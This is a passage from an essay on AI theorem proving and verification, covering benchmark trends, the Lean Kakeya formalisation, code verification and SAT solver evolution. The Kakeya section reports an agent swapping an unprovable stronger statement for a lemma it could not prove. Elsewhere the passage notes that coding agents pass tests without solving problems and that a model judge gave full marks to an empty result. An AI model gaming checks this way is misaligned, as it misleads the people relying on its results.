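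The evidence therefore favours a bend in spring 2025 over the other explanations. Different methods kept the rate high until mid-2026, when almost no PutnamBench problems remained unsolved. Harder tests are needed to tell whether it has stayed high since then.

The change may have started earlier inside Google DeepMind. AlphaProof was already proving hard Olympiad problems in July 2024, when the best method tested on PutnamBench solved one of its 640 problems. Rute wanted to see AlphaProof tested on PutnamBench, but he worried that a score obtained with days of computation per problem wouldn't show whether the algorithm was good or had just used a lot of computation. The bend in published scores marks when other teams could achieve similar results, often with less computation.

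### Forecasts made beforehand

The IMO Grand Challenge, the proposal that gave miniF2F its "formal to formal" format, set a goal but no deadline. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would improve, discussed the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano restated their positions in a February 2022 forum post, after OpenAI published its expert iteration results. He put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

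OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the last contest that counted toward the challenge, with proofs in ordinary language. The challenge required formal proofs, which were harder to produce. Seed-Prover had proved four of the six problems by the deadline, and it is unclear when Aristotle finished its five. GPT-5.6 Sol proved all six of the 2026 problems in Lean.

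If proofs in ordinary language count, Yudkowsky gave the actual outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano did. This is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view of AI progress, since it shifts the odds in his favor by a factor of only about two. Both forecasters put the probability of gold by 2025 below 50%.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of any contest up to 2025. Under his rule for choosing the hardest problem, it was problem 3 in 2024, which AlphaProof failed to solve, and problem 6 in 2025, which the gold-medal systems failed to solve. The results therefore fit his lower forecast, although AlphaProof solved the 2024 problem that only five contestants had solved.

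Tsoukalas and colleagues said in 2024 that progress on PutnamBench would need "significant breakthroughs" in planning proofs, inventing lemmas, and finding and using library facts, and gave no date. They were right about planning, which was central to Hilbert and both versions of Seed-Prover. But the basic method of sketching a proof and filling the gaps dates from 2022, so much of the later progress came from models that could carry it out well. Library search mattered less than they expected in at least one case, since extra Lean tools made very little difference to Patel's agents.

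George Tsoukalas made a more specific prediction in March 2025, when the general-purpose models had just scored zero. He thought an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet might take first place on the leaderboard, which then required only nine solved problems, if it could revise its proofs repeatedly. He was right that revision would matter, but nine months later the best coding agent solved more than twenty times nine problems.

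## Research mathematics and software verification

Research mathematics and software verification are harder tests than the Putnam, and they are also where people most want to use these systems.

Chen and Jiang pointed out that research often requires new definitions. Each one needs its own basic lemmas before anyone can prove much about it, and the whole proof may run to hundreds of thousands of lines. A good student can solve a contest problem in a few hours, whereas an open question may have no short proof, or no proof at all.

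Even textbook exercises pose some of these difficulties. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned 778 exercises in optimisation, numerical linear algebra and numerical analysis into 1,000 Lean theorems. The exercises often rely on an algorithm or notation from earlier in the chapter, so the team's software had to trace the references and write the missing definitions into each statement. In the first review, 26.5% of the candidate exercises passed, and repairs raised the usable share to 54.3%.

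In applied mathematics, the prover may also have to produce a useful answer. *Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of minimising ½xᵀAx − bᵀx, where A is a symmetric positive-definite matrix. The answer is x = A⁻¹b. If the Lean theorem only claims that a minimum exists, a model can prove it from general facts about continuous functions without finding x. The paper therefore requires the model to give a formula for x and then prove that it is optimal. General-purpose reasoning models consistently beat specialised provers on these tasks, perhaps because training on proofs made the provers worse at following other instructions.

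### Benchmarks beyond contests

The results below come from lean-eval, from Vals AI's *ProofBench*, from Li and colleagues for FormalQualBench, and from Long and colleagues for CAM-Bench.

| Benchmark | Date | Best system | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean-eval | Sep 2026 | AxiomProver, 264 theorems | – |
| ProofBench, 100 theorems | autumn 2026 | Aleph and three Claude models, 100% | three Claude models, 100% |
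| FormalQualBench, 23 theorems | May 2026 | MerLean-Prover, 10 | three coding agents, 5 each |
| CAM-Bench | May 2026 | M2F, 71.5% of a sample of 200 | GPT-5.4 as an agent, 44.0% of all 778 |

lean-eval's maintainers look for hard theorems that can be stated in Lean mostly with mathlib's existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of preparation. They prefer theorems with a published proof in ordinary language. According to Lean, anyone may submit problems and solutions, and a problem counts as solved only if comparator accepts the solution.

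AxiomProver has proved theorems far more advanced than Putnam problems, including Mostow's rigidity theorem in geometry and Milnor's theorem that there are seven-dimensional spheres with an unusual smooth structure. One challenge, named after Kevin Buzzard, required the prover to construct the Jacobian of a compact Riemann surface and prove its properties.

The ranking does not compare systems under controlled conditions, because entrants may use any amount of computation and human help. It is also unfair to Aristotle, since the maintainers usually dropped a problem if a single query to Aristotle solved it. An earlier copy of the ranking had ByteDance's Seed Prover first with 45 theorems. The set of problems seems to have grown since then, which partly explains the rise from 45 to 264.

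Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, built **ProofBench** with a team of Lean experts. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, the 100 problems are private and at graduate or advanced undergraduate level. A model receives each theorem in English and in Lean, and has up to 40 turns in which it can search mathlib and run code.

Three Claude models (Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) had perfect scores, while GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each missed one problem. Sonnet 5, the predecessor of Sonnet 5.5, had scored 77%. Sonnet 5.5 cost $0.56 per problem, compared with $9.35 for Aleph. The benchmark can no longer measure progress by the leading models.

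On FormalQualBench, Codex, Claude Code with written Lean instructions, and opencode running Claude Opus each proved five of the 23 theorems. Extra tools did not clearly help. Claude Code proved four theorems on its own and three with a set of Lean tools, a difference that could easily be chance. MerLean-Prover repeated its success on four theorems, proving each in all eight further runs. These scores are probably out of date because they predate the models that now lead ProofBench.

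On CAM-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best when models wrote complete proofs, solving 19.7% of the exercises in up to 32 attempts. But the tested models' solutions in ordinary language were correct 70% to 84% of the time on a single attempt. GPT-5.4's score rose from 11.7% to 44.0% when it could respond to Lean's errors and use Lean tools, although it used about two million tokens per exercise.

M2F, which was built for longer formalisations, and Aristotle each had up to eight hours per exercise. M2F solved 143 of the 200 exercises in the sample and Aristotle solved 125. Long and colleagues attribute 39 of M2F's 57 failures at least partly to difficulty organising long proofs and 31 at least partly to missing or misused library facts, with some failures counted in both groups. Both causes matter much less in contests, where proofs are shorter and the library covers the basic concepts.

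Long and colleagues also cite RLMEval, a 2025 benchmark based on research-level Lean projects, as evidence that success on curated benchmarks doesn't necessarily carry over to real formalisation work.

### The Kakeya conjecture in Lean

*Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest well-documented example, a formalisation of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. The conjecture is that a set in three-dimensional space containing a unit line segment in every direction must have Hausdorff dimension three, even though it can have zero volume. Hausdorff dimension is a measure of size that can take fractional values. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had already proved the conjecture, so the task was to translate a known proof into Lean.

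The finished project has about 650,000 lines. Its main theorem, for compact sets, assumes one difficult estimate as an explicit hypothesis. A separate team from Nankai University and ByteDance proved that estimate in Lean, and combining the two results gives the theorem without the hypothesis. A script rebuilds the library and confirms that the main theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean has therefore checked the whole deduction, but it cannot check whether the definitions express what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. Members of the project reviewed the definitions.

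From May to early September, contributors wrote and reviewed statements while AI agents proved them. In the last two weeks, one person directed Claude Fable 5.1, which ran many agents in parallel. In 12 days, this final stage added about 592,000 lines, at most 288,000 of which were new. At 10,000 lines a day, an engineer would need about two months to read the whole project.

The most important human corrections were to statements rather than proofs. One agent could not prove a lemma, so it replaced the statement with a stronger one that was unprovable, and a mathematician noticed. In a later case, a proposition assumed that the convex hull of a family of tubes equals a flat box, which is impossible. Earlier reviews had overlooked this assumption, and Claude Fable 5.1 proved the faulty proposition from it alone.

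Such mistakes waste work but can't make the final theorem false. The final check would reveal any lemma without a proof, and Lean would reject any later step that needed more than a proved lemma provides. A reader who wants to trust the result can therefore concentrate on the main statement and the definitions it uses. Checking these still takes skill, but they are a tiny part of the 650,000 lines.

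Proving individual lemmas was becoming cheap. Asher and colleagues gave seven models one attempt at each of 52 lemmas from four finished projects. Each model proved between 45 and 52 of them, at an average cost of 4 to 53 cents per solved lemma. The cheapest model to prove all 52 cost 8 cents per lemma. Deciding which definitions and lemmas a large project needs is harder.

Checking statements becomes more important when people are less involved. Meta's Atlas project used thousands of agents to turn textbooks into more than 45,000 Lean declarations. Within hours of its release, experts found theorems whose assumptions included their conclusions and definitions that had become trivial. The project's language-model judge had given one empty result five out of five.

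Other large projects depended more on people. In 2025, Math Inc.'s agent Gauss completed a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, which describes how accurately a formula predicts the number of primes. Asher and colleagues report that people gave Gauss targeted guidance.

### Open problems

An open problem is a stronger test because the prover can't translate a published proof. The clearest case so far is DeepMind's system, which solved nine of 353 Erdős problems, both finding the arguments and writing the proofs in Lean. That is a low success rate by contest standards, but mathematicians had not solved those nine.

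Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, reported a much longer proof in July 2026, which uses 1.2 million lines to show that Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false. The conjecture limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. People worked with AI on the proof and submitted it to lean-eval. The proof is not verified until comparator accepts the file.

Lean-eval's solved list also includes a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, a way of giving it complex coordinates that fit together smoothly. Whether one exists had been a famous open question for decades. The listing shows that comparator accepted a Lean proof, but not whether AxiomProver found the argument or formalised someone else's.

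In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. Lean can confirm those proofs, but mathematicians still have to compare each formal statement with the claim in the manuscript. The results without Lean proofs depend on ordinary review, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors. Caution is warranted, because Asher and colleagues cite a study in which 68.5% of 200 candidate solutions produced with Gemini for Erdős problems were fundamentally flawed.

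These cases show that current systems can prove some new results, but they don't give a success rate. Apart from DeepMind's 353 problems, the number of failed attempts is unknown.

### How a program property becomes a theorem

To prove something about a program in Lean, one first has to represent the program in Lean. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) used Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into Lean functions. Any operation that could fail, such as an addition whose result might be too large to store, returns either a value or a failure. The specification is a theorem about what the function returns.

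Suppose a Rust function finds the midpoint of two unsigned 32-bit numbers by computing (lo + hi)/2. The specification might be:

For all lo ≤ hi, the function returns a number m with lo ≤ m ≤ hi.

This is obvious for ordinary whole numbers but false for the program, which can't store a number larger than 4,294,967,295. If lo and hi are both 3 billion, their sum is too large and the function fails, so a prover can prove the negation with this counterexample. If the programmer writes lo + (hi − lo)/2 instead, the specification is true. The prover then has to show that neither the subtraction nor the addition can go out of range before it proves the inequalities.

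Verifying a loop also requires an invariant, a claim that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. For a loop that adds up a list, the invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the items read so far. When the loop has read every item, the total must therefore be the sum of the whole list. Real programs may need several invariants at once, about values, list lengths and the range of every number.

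The resulting proof is about the Lean translation, not the original program. Ganguly and colleagues compared the two by running them on the same test inputs, and 2,045 of 2,356 programs passed every stage of translation and testing. Passing these tests is good evidence that a translation is faithful, but not proof.

### Results on software

Ganguly and colleagues, mostly at Amazon Web Services, built EasyProver from Claude Fable 5 without extra training. An agent can pass part of a proof to another agent, which starts with a fresh context and returns only its useful results. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. The table combines their results with earlier ones they collected, on benchmarks that ask for proofs about Lean programs:

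| Prover | Attempts | VERINA (189 tasks) | CLEVER (161) | AlgoVeri (77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in VERINA's original tests, 2025 | 1 | 4.9% | – | – |
| General-purpose models | 128 | 10.6–19.6% | 11.2–23.6% | 5.2–18.2% |
| Specialised neural provers | 128 | 15.9–24.3% | 23.0–25.5% | 19.5–23.4% |
| Aristotle, 2025 | – | 84.7% | – | – |
| Goedel-Code-Prover, March 2026 | 32 | 68.8% | 54.0% | 62.3% |
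| Aleph, 2026 | – | 100% | – | – |
| EasyProver, October 2026 | 1 | 100% | 79.0% of 143 | 100% |

Goedel-Code-Prover trains a model to split a verification goal into smaller lemmas. On VERINA, the model solved almost three times as many tasks as the best specialised prover in the comparison, with a quarter as many attempts. As in contest mathematics, splitting a proof well seems to help much more than making more attempts.

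EasyProver's row counts refutations as well as proofs, which is reasonable for finding faults but slightly inflates the scores. Aristotle's VERINA score rises from 84.7% to 96.8% under the same rule. EasyProver's CLEVER score also leaves out 18 tasks that did not translate to its version of Lean.

The change was larger on NTP4VC, a set of 600 verification conditions from industrial software. A verification condition is a logical formula that a tool generates from a program and its specification, and the program is correct if all its conditions are true. In the original tests, no model or specialised prover solved more than 3% with eight attempts. EasyProver proved 588 of the 600 and refuted nine. A refutation can reveal a bug in the program, a faulty specification or a bad translation.

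These results don't show how much of the gain comes from EasyProver's design, because Ganguly and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5 with ordinary Lean tools. That simpler set-up might have done nearly as well.

They also built a harder benchmark, AEGIS, from competitive programming problems. One agent writes a solution in Rust, Aeneas translates it, and another agent writes specifications. Given 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements (52.7%). It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of explicit contracts, which are full descriptions of what the program must do.

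That score probably understates what EasyProver can do. Some of the 943 unresolved statements may be false, since a language model wrote them and an automatic search for counterexamples would not catch every error. The short time limit probably also lowered the score, but measuring by how much would require longer runs.

Even AEGIS uses single functions without closures, hash tables or shared mutable data, so it is much simpler than most working software. Lean FRO reports that Microsoft Research has used Lean and Aeneas on production code, verifying algorithms in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptography library. Such a project is better evidence of practical value than a benchmark, but it gives no score to compare with those of earlier provers.

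### Which results show a trend

Outside contest mathematics, the longest series of results is on PISA, the set of theorems from Isabelle's archive. Thor proved 57.0% of them in 2022. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reached 69.1% with one attempt and 79.2% with eight. The log-odds therefore rose by roughly 0.2 to 0.35 a year, similar to the slow early progress on miniF2F. But the 2025 result came from a fine-tuned model with a hammer, so it can't show what long reasoning and agents would achieve on the same theorems.

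Several results from 2025 and 2026 establish a rapid rise in scores on VERINA. The score went from 4.9% to 84.7% within 2025, a gain of 4.7 in log-odds. Extra attempts explain only part of this gain, since specialised provers had reached at most 24.3% with 128 attempts. VERINA has no results from before 2025, so we can't tell from this benchmark whether progress was slower earlier.

Lean-eval has two sets of results, on what seem to be different sets of problems. ProofBench compares many models at a single point in time, so it shows that newer versions do better but doesn't measure a long-run rate of improvement. FormalQualBench, CAM-Bench and AEGIS each have only one set of results, and the large formalisations are individual achievements with no common scale for comparing them.

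The rise therefore extends well beyond contest problems, at least to graduate exercises and proofs about small programs. No benchmark has comparable scores from before and after spring 2025, so it is unknown whether progress on these problems also accelerated then. Running current agents on PISA would be an easy way to find out.

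## What the case shows about fields called resistant to deep learning

Neural networks transformed image and speech recognition after 2012, while symbolic provers kept improving as slowly as before. In 2020 an observer could have concluded that theorem proving resists deep learning. People can conclude the same about any field that deep learning has not yet changed.

### Early sceptics and optimists

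Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician who has used proof assistants since the late 1990s, provided a premise for this argument but did not accept its conclusion. In a 2024 conference paper, *Automated Reasoning for Mathematics*, he wrote that automated reasoning had had "almost no impact at all on mathematics". He was judging the tools by their use, not by benchmarks. Few mathematicians had ever used one, and most of the people he considered best at formalisation used very little automation.

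Avigad thought the biggest obstacles might be sociological, and he expected change soon. His explanation had little to do with what machines can learn. Symbolic provers derive consequences from axioms, whereas mathematicians want to classify structures and build theories. When a prover settled the Robbins conjecture, about axioms for Boolean algebra, in 1996, the New York Times reported it, but few mathematicians had heard of the problem. In an earlier essay, *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023), Avigad had called machine learning's success in mathematics "mixed" but noted that a proof checker gives a clear signal of success.

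High scores on Putnam problems don't refute Avigad's claim, because they don't change how mathematicians work. The Kakeya formalisation and DeepMind's nine Erdős problems are better evidence that the impact has begun, though it is still small compared with mathematics as a whole.

Urban and Vyskočil (2012), in *Theorem Proving in Large Formal Mathematics as an Emerging AI Field*, made one of the most specific early cases for learning. If a program learns to choose library facts for a proof and its choice differs from the human author's, the usual test of a learning program would count this as an error. In mathematics, a symbolic prover can try the chosen facts, and if it finds a proof, the program was right. In a 2005 experiment on 12,529 Mizar theorems, a simple learner chose the facts and provers then proved 2,408 theorems. Of these proofs, 329 used fewer facts than the human ones.

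In 2020, the machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy wrote that success at autoformalisation "would represent a breakthrough for general AI", as quoted in *Towards Autoformalization of Mathematics and Code Correctness* (2023). *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (2024) dates the first deep-learning attempts at autoformalisation to 2018, so he wrote this when there was little success to point to.

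### Three meanings of "resistant"

Calling a field resistant can mean that deep learning has brought no gain so far, that the methods tried bring no gain, or that no gain is possible in principle.

"No gain so far" was a fair description of TPTP for most of the decade. For theorem proving as a whole it stopped being true in 2020, when GPT-f more than doubled the best score on Metamath. Even while it was true, it said little about the future. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about a field's yearly chance of a breakthrough and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n years without one, the chance of none in the next m years is

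(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After ten years without a breakthrough, the chance of at least one in the next ten is 1 − 11/21, or 48%. A real forecaster would have more information, but ten years without a breakthrough is weak evidence that one will never come.

"No gain from the methods tried" describes such fields more accurately than "resistant to deep learning." Learned guidance for symbolic provers helped a lot on Mizar but did not visibly speed up progress on TPTP, and the large gains came from a different approach. But a method can also fail because its model is too weak. Draft, Sketch, and Prove gained almost ten points on miniF2F when Liu and colleagues reran it with a newer model and set-up. Later systems that sketch a proof and fill in the gaps solved most of PutnamBench. Methods that disappoint therefore need to be retested as models improve.

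The results since 2020 refute the claim that deep learning can't in principle bring any gain, at least for contest problems and graduate exercises. Turing showed that no program can decide every statement of arithmetic, but that limit applies to symbolic provers too. It is still an open question whether language models can build the kind of new theory that Avigad says mathematicians value.

### What may have ended the delay

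The exact checker can't explain the timing, since Mizar's developers began work on theirs in 1974, but expert iteration and repeated attempts would not have worked without one. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) lists other tasks with checkable results. In lossless compression, for example, a program can decompress the file and compare it with the original. Ordinary programming meets this condition only partly, because tests cover only some inputs and coding agents sometimes pass them without solving the problem.

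Written mathematics is even older than proof checkers, but models that could use it were new. Pretraining on text greatly improved GPT-f. Hilbert did far worse with a weaker planner, which suggests that ideas from ordinary-language mathematics still mattered in 2025. Law and medicine also have huge literatures, but no program can check a legal argument or a diagnosis the way Lean checks a proof.

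Autoformalised practice problems fit the timing better, because they first helped Thor in 2022 and most of the strongest provers later trained on them. The evidence that they are necessary is weaker. Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam with general-purpose models, although those models may have seen formalised problems in training. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) found that researchers in planning and knowledge representation were doing much the same translation, often under other names.

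Large test-time budgets account for a little under half of the gap between GPT-f and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on miniF2F. They are useful only where failed attempts take little time and money. A drug company, for example, can't run thousands of clinical trials to find one that succeeds.

The gains therefore most likely came when they did because language models had become good enough to use the old literature and checker. Translated problems and longer reasoning probably added to the gains. No experiment has separated the four conditions across the whole period, so we don't know how much each contributed.

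### Whether the old curve changed at all

A defender of the resistance argument could accept all this and still say that the original trend continued. Symbolic provers still win CASC under its tight limits on time and hardware, and TPTP's figures show only slow progress up to 2023. On this view, language models solved a new task with new methods, without addressing the old one. Symbolic search is also still improving, as ViaLean's 50.0% on miniF2F suggests. Xu regards the two approaches as complementary. A model can suggest a useful lemma or an example, and symbolic search can work out the consequences.

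A mathematician who can wait a day for an important lemma may not care how it is proved. The method matters more to an Isabelle user who expects Sledgehammer to answer within seconds, or to someone running a verification tool that generates thousands of small goals. Aleph took several hours on average for each Putnam problem.

Each side is right about a different forecast. In 2015, the old trend was a good basis for predicting whether TPTP ratings would fall sharply by 2023, but not for predicting whether computers could prove Olympiad problems by 2025. Giving current agents several hours on each of TPTP's unsolved problems would show how much of this difference comes from the limits on time and hardware.

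### SAT solving as a test

In SAT solving, language models have been improving the symbolic programs themselves. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and decides whether any assignment makes it true. In the formula

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y),

the last part makes y false, the middle part then makes x false, and the first part fails. No assignment works, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

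Chip designers and software verifiers depend on these solvers, and Avigad counts them among automated reasoning's few successes in mathematics. In 2017 Marijn Heule used one to show that 160 is the largest n for which the numbers 1 to n can be split into five groups so that no group contains a solution to x + y = z.

SAT solving has a large technical literature, problems that are already formal, and exact checkers. A program can check a satisfying assignment by substituting the values into the formula, and the SAT Competition's *Output Format* requires main-track solvers to supply a proof when they report that a formula is unsatisfiable.

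In AutoSAT, Yiwen Sun and colleagues let a language model rewrite a few heuristics in a simple solver. The modified version beat the older solver MiniSat on 12 of 19 datasets but beat the much stronger Kissat on only four.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, let agents edit whole solvers, starting with five from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 rounds, Claude models planned and wrote changes. The team's software rejected any version that crashed, gave a wrong answer or produced an invalid proof, then timed the rest on the 400 formulas from 2024. In a 20-round trial without the initial written rules, seven rounds failed and eight produced much slower solvers.

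On the 2025 competition's formulas, which the agents had not used, the best new solver solved 347 and the official winner solved 334. The improvement carried over to another year's problems, but it was only about 4%, and Yu and colleagues measured it on their own machines. They call the 2025 winner human-designed, but Green and colleagues say its developers had also used language models to optimise it. If so, the comparison is between two machine-assisted solvers.

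Green and colleagues gave up generality by dividing a public collection of formulas into 189 families, each with a common origin, and having GPT-5.6 Sol write a new solver for each family at an average cost of $37. The formulas in one family encode the question of whether a given number of rooks can stand on a chessboard without attacking each other. A general solver treats such a formula only as thousands of logical variables, but the specialised solver detects the chessboard structure and proves that there are more rooks than rows.

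They compared each specialist with whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on that family's training formulas. Their measure was average running time, with a failure counted as twice the time limit. On formulas held back from the agents, the results were as follows:

| | Solving only | Solving and checking |
|---|---|---|
| Families on which the specialist did better | 121 of 189 | 121 of 189 |
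| Average improvement (geometric mean) | 12.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Families with at least a 100-fold improvement | 27% | 14% |

Checking matters because a fast solver can write a proof that takes a long time to check. On one family of problems, a specialist solver scored 917 times better than the old solver, but nearly four times worse once checking was included.

The specialists generalised well to new formulas from the same family, with almost the same median score as on the training formulas. But most would not run on other families. They beat the existing tools on formulas from new targets in only two of five real applications. In simulations, building a specialist was the best choice for most families only when there were more than about 2,000 formulas to solve. The agents combined known algorithms from the literature and wrote fast code for them, but invented no new ones.

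Green and colleagues also merged more than a hundred early specialists into one general solver, which they say won the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition. The "SAT track" was probably the ranking for satisfiable formulas, because SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) names a different winner of the main track, satsuma-iter+kissat, which solved 276 formulas.

There are similar results for SMT solvers. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a solver from scratch that solved nearly as many problems as established solvers. However, the solver handled only one theory, and producing proofs took considerable human help. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026), agents improved the existing solver cvc5 by changing only its settings, and the gains held in both benchmark years.

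SAT solving met all the conditions that seem to have helped theorem proving, and language models improved SAT solvers. But the general gain was a few percent, far less than the jump on PutnamBench, and the very large gains came on narrower problems. Favourable conditions therefore seem to be a reason to expect some progress, but they don't reliably predict how much.

### Signs of an approaching change

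A more useful sign may be a large gap between what models can do informally and what they can do in a form a machine can check. Models had such a gap on PutnamBench in mid-2025, and lemma-by-lemma provers closed it by December. Models could already do the mathematics, and developers mainly had to get them to write it in Lean.

Rare successes are another sign, because a checker can find them and developers can then train models on them. A third sign is that an old method improves whenever someone puts a newer model into it, as happened with Draft, Sketch, and Prove.

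All three signs come from a field whose outcome is already known, so they may just be things that happened to come before the change. Lean's growing community and large companies' spending also came before it. Some plausible signs also appeared far too early. By 2012 Urban and Vyskočil had a checker, a learning program and a library of more than 50,000 theorems, but GPT-f came eight years later and the bend in the curve came thirteen years later.

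Experts who expected success also found it hard to predict when it would come. In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026), Urban recalls estimating in 2014 that autoformalisation would take 25 years to become usable. He calls that estimate conservative, and autoformalisation became usable in about half that time.

A fair test would choose the signs and the fields in advance, and include fields where the signs are present but little has happened. In SAT solving, for example, the competition organisers could run the 2024 winner alongside each new winner on that year's new formulas. A forecaster who expects a break in the trend would have to say beforehand how fast the new winners' lead over the 2024 winner should grow.
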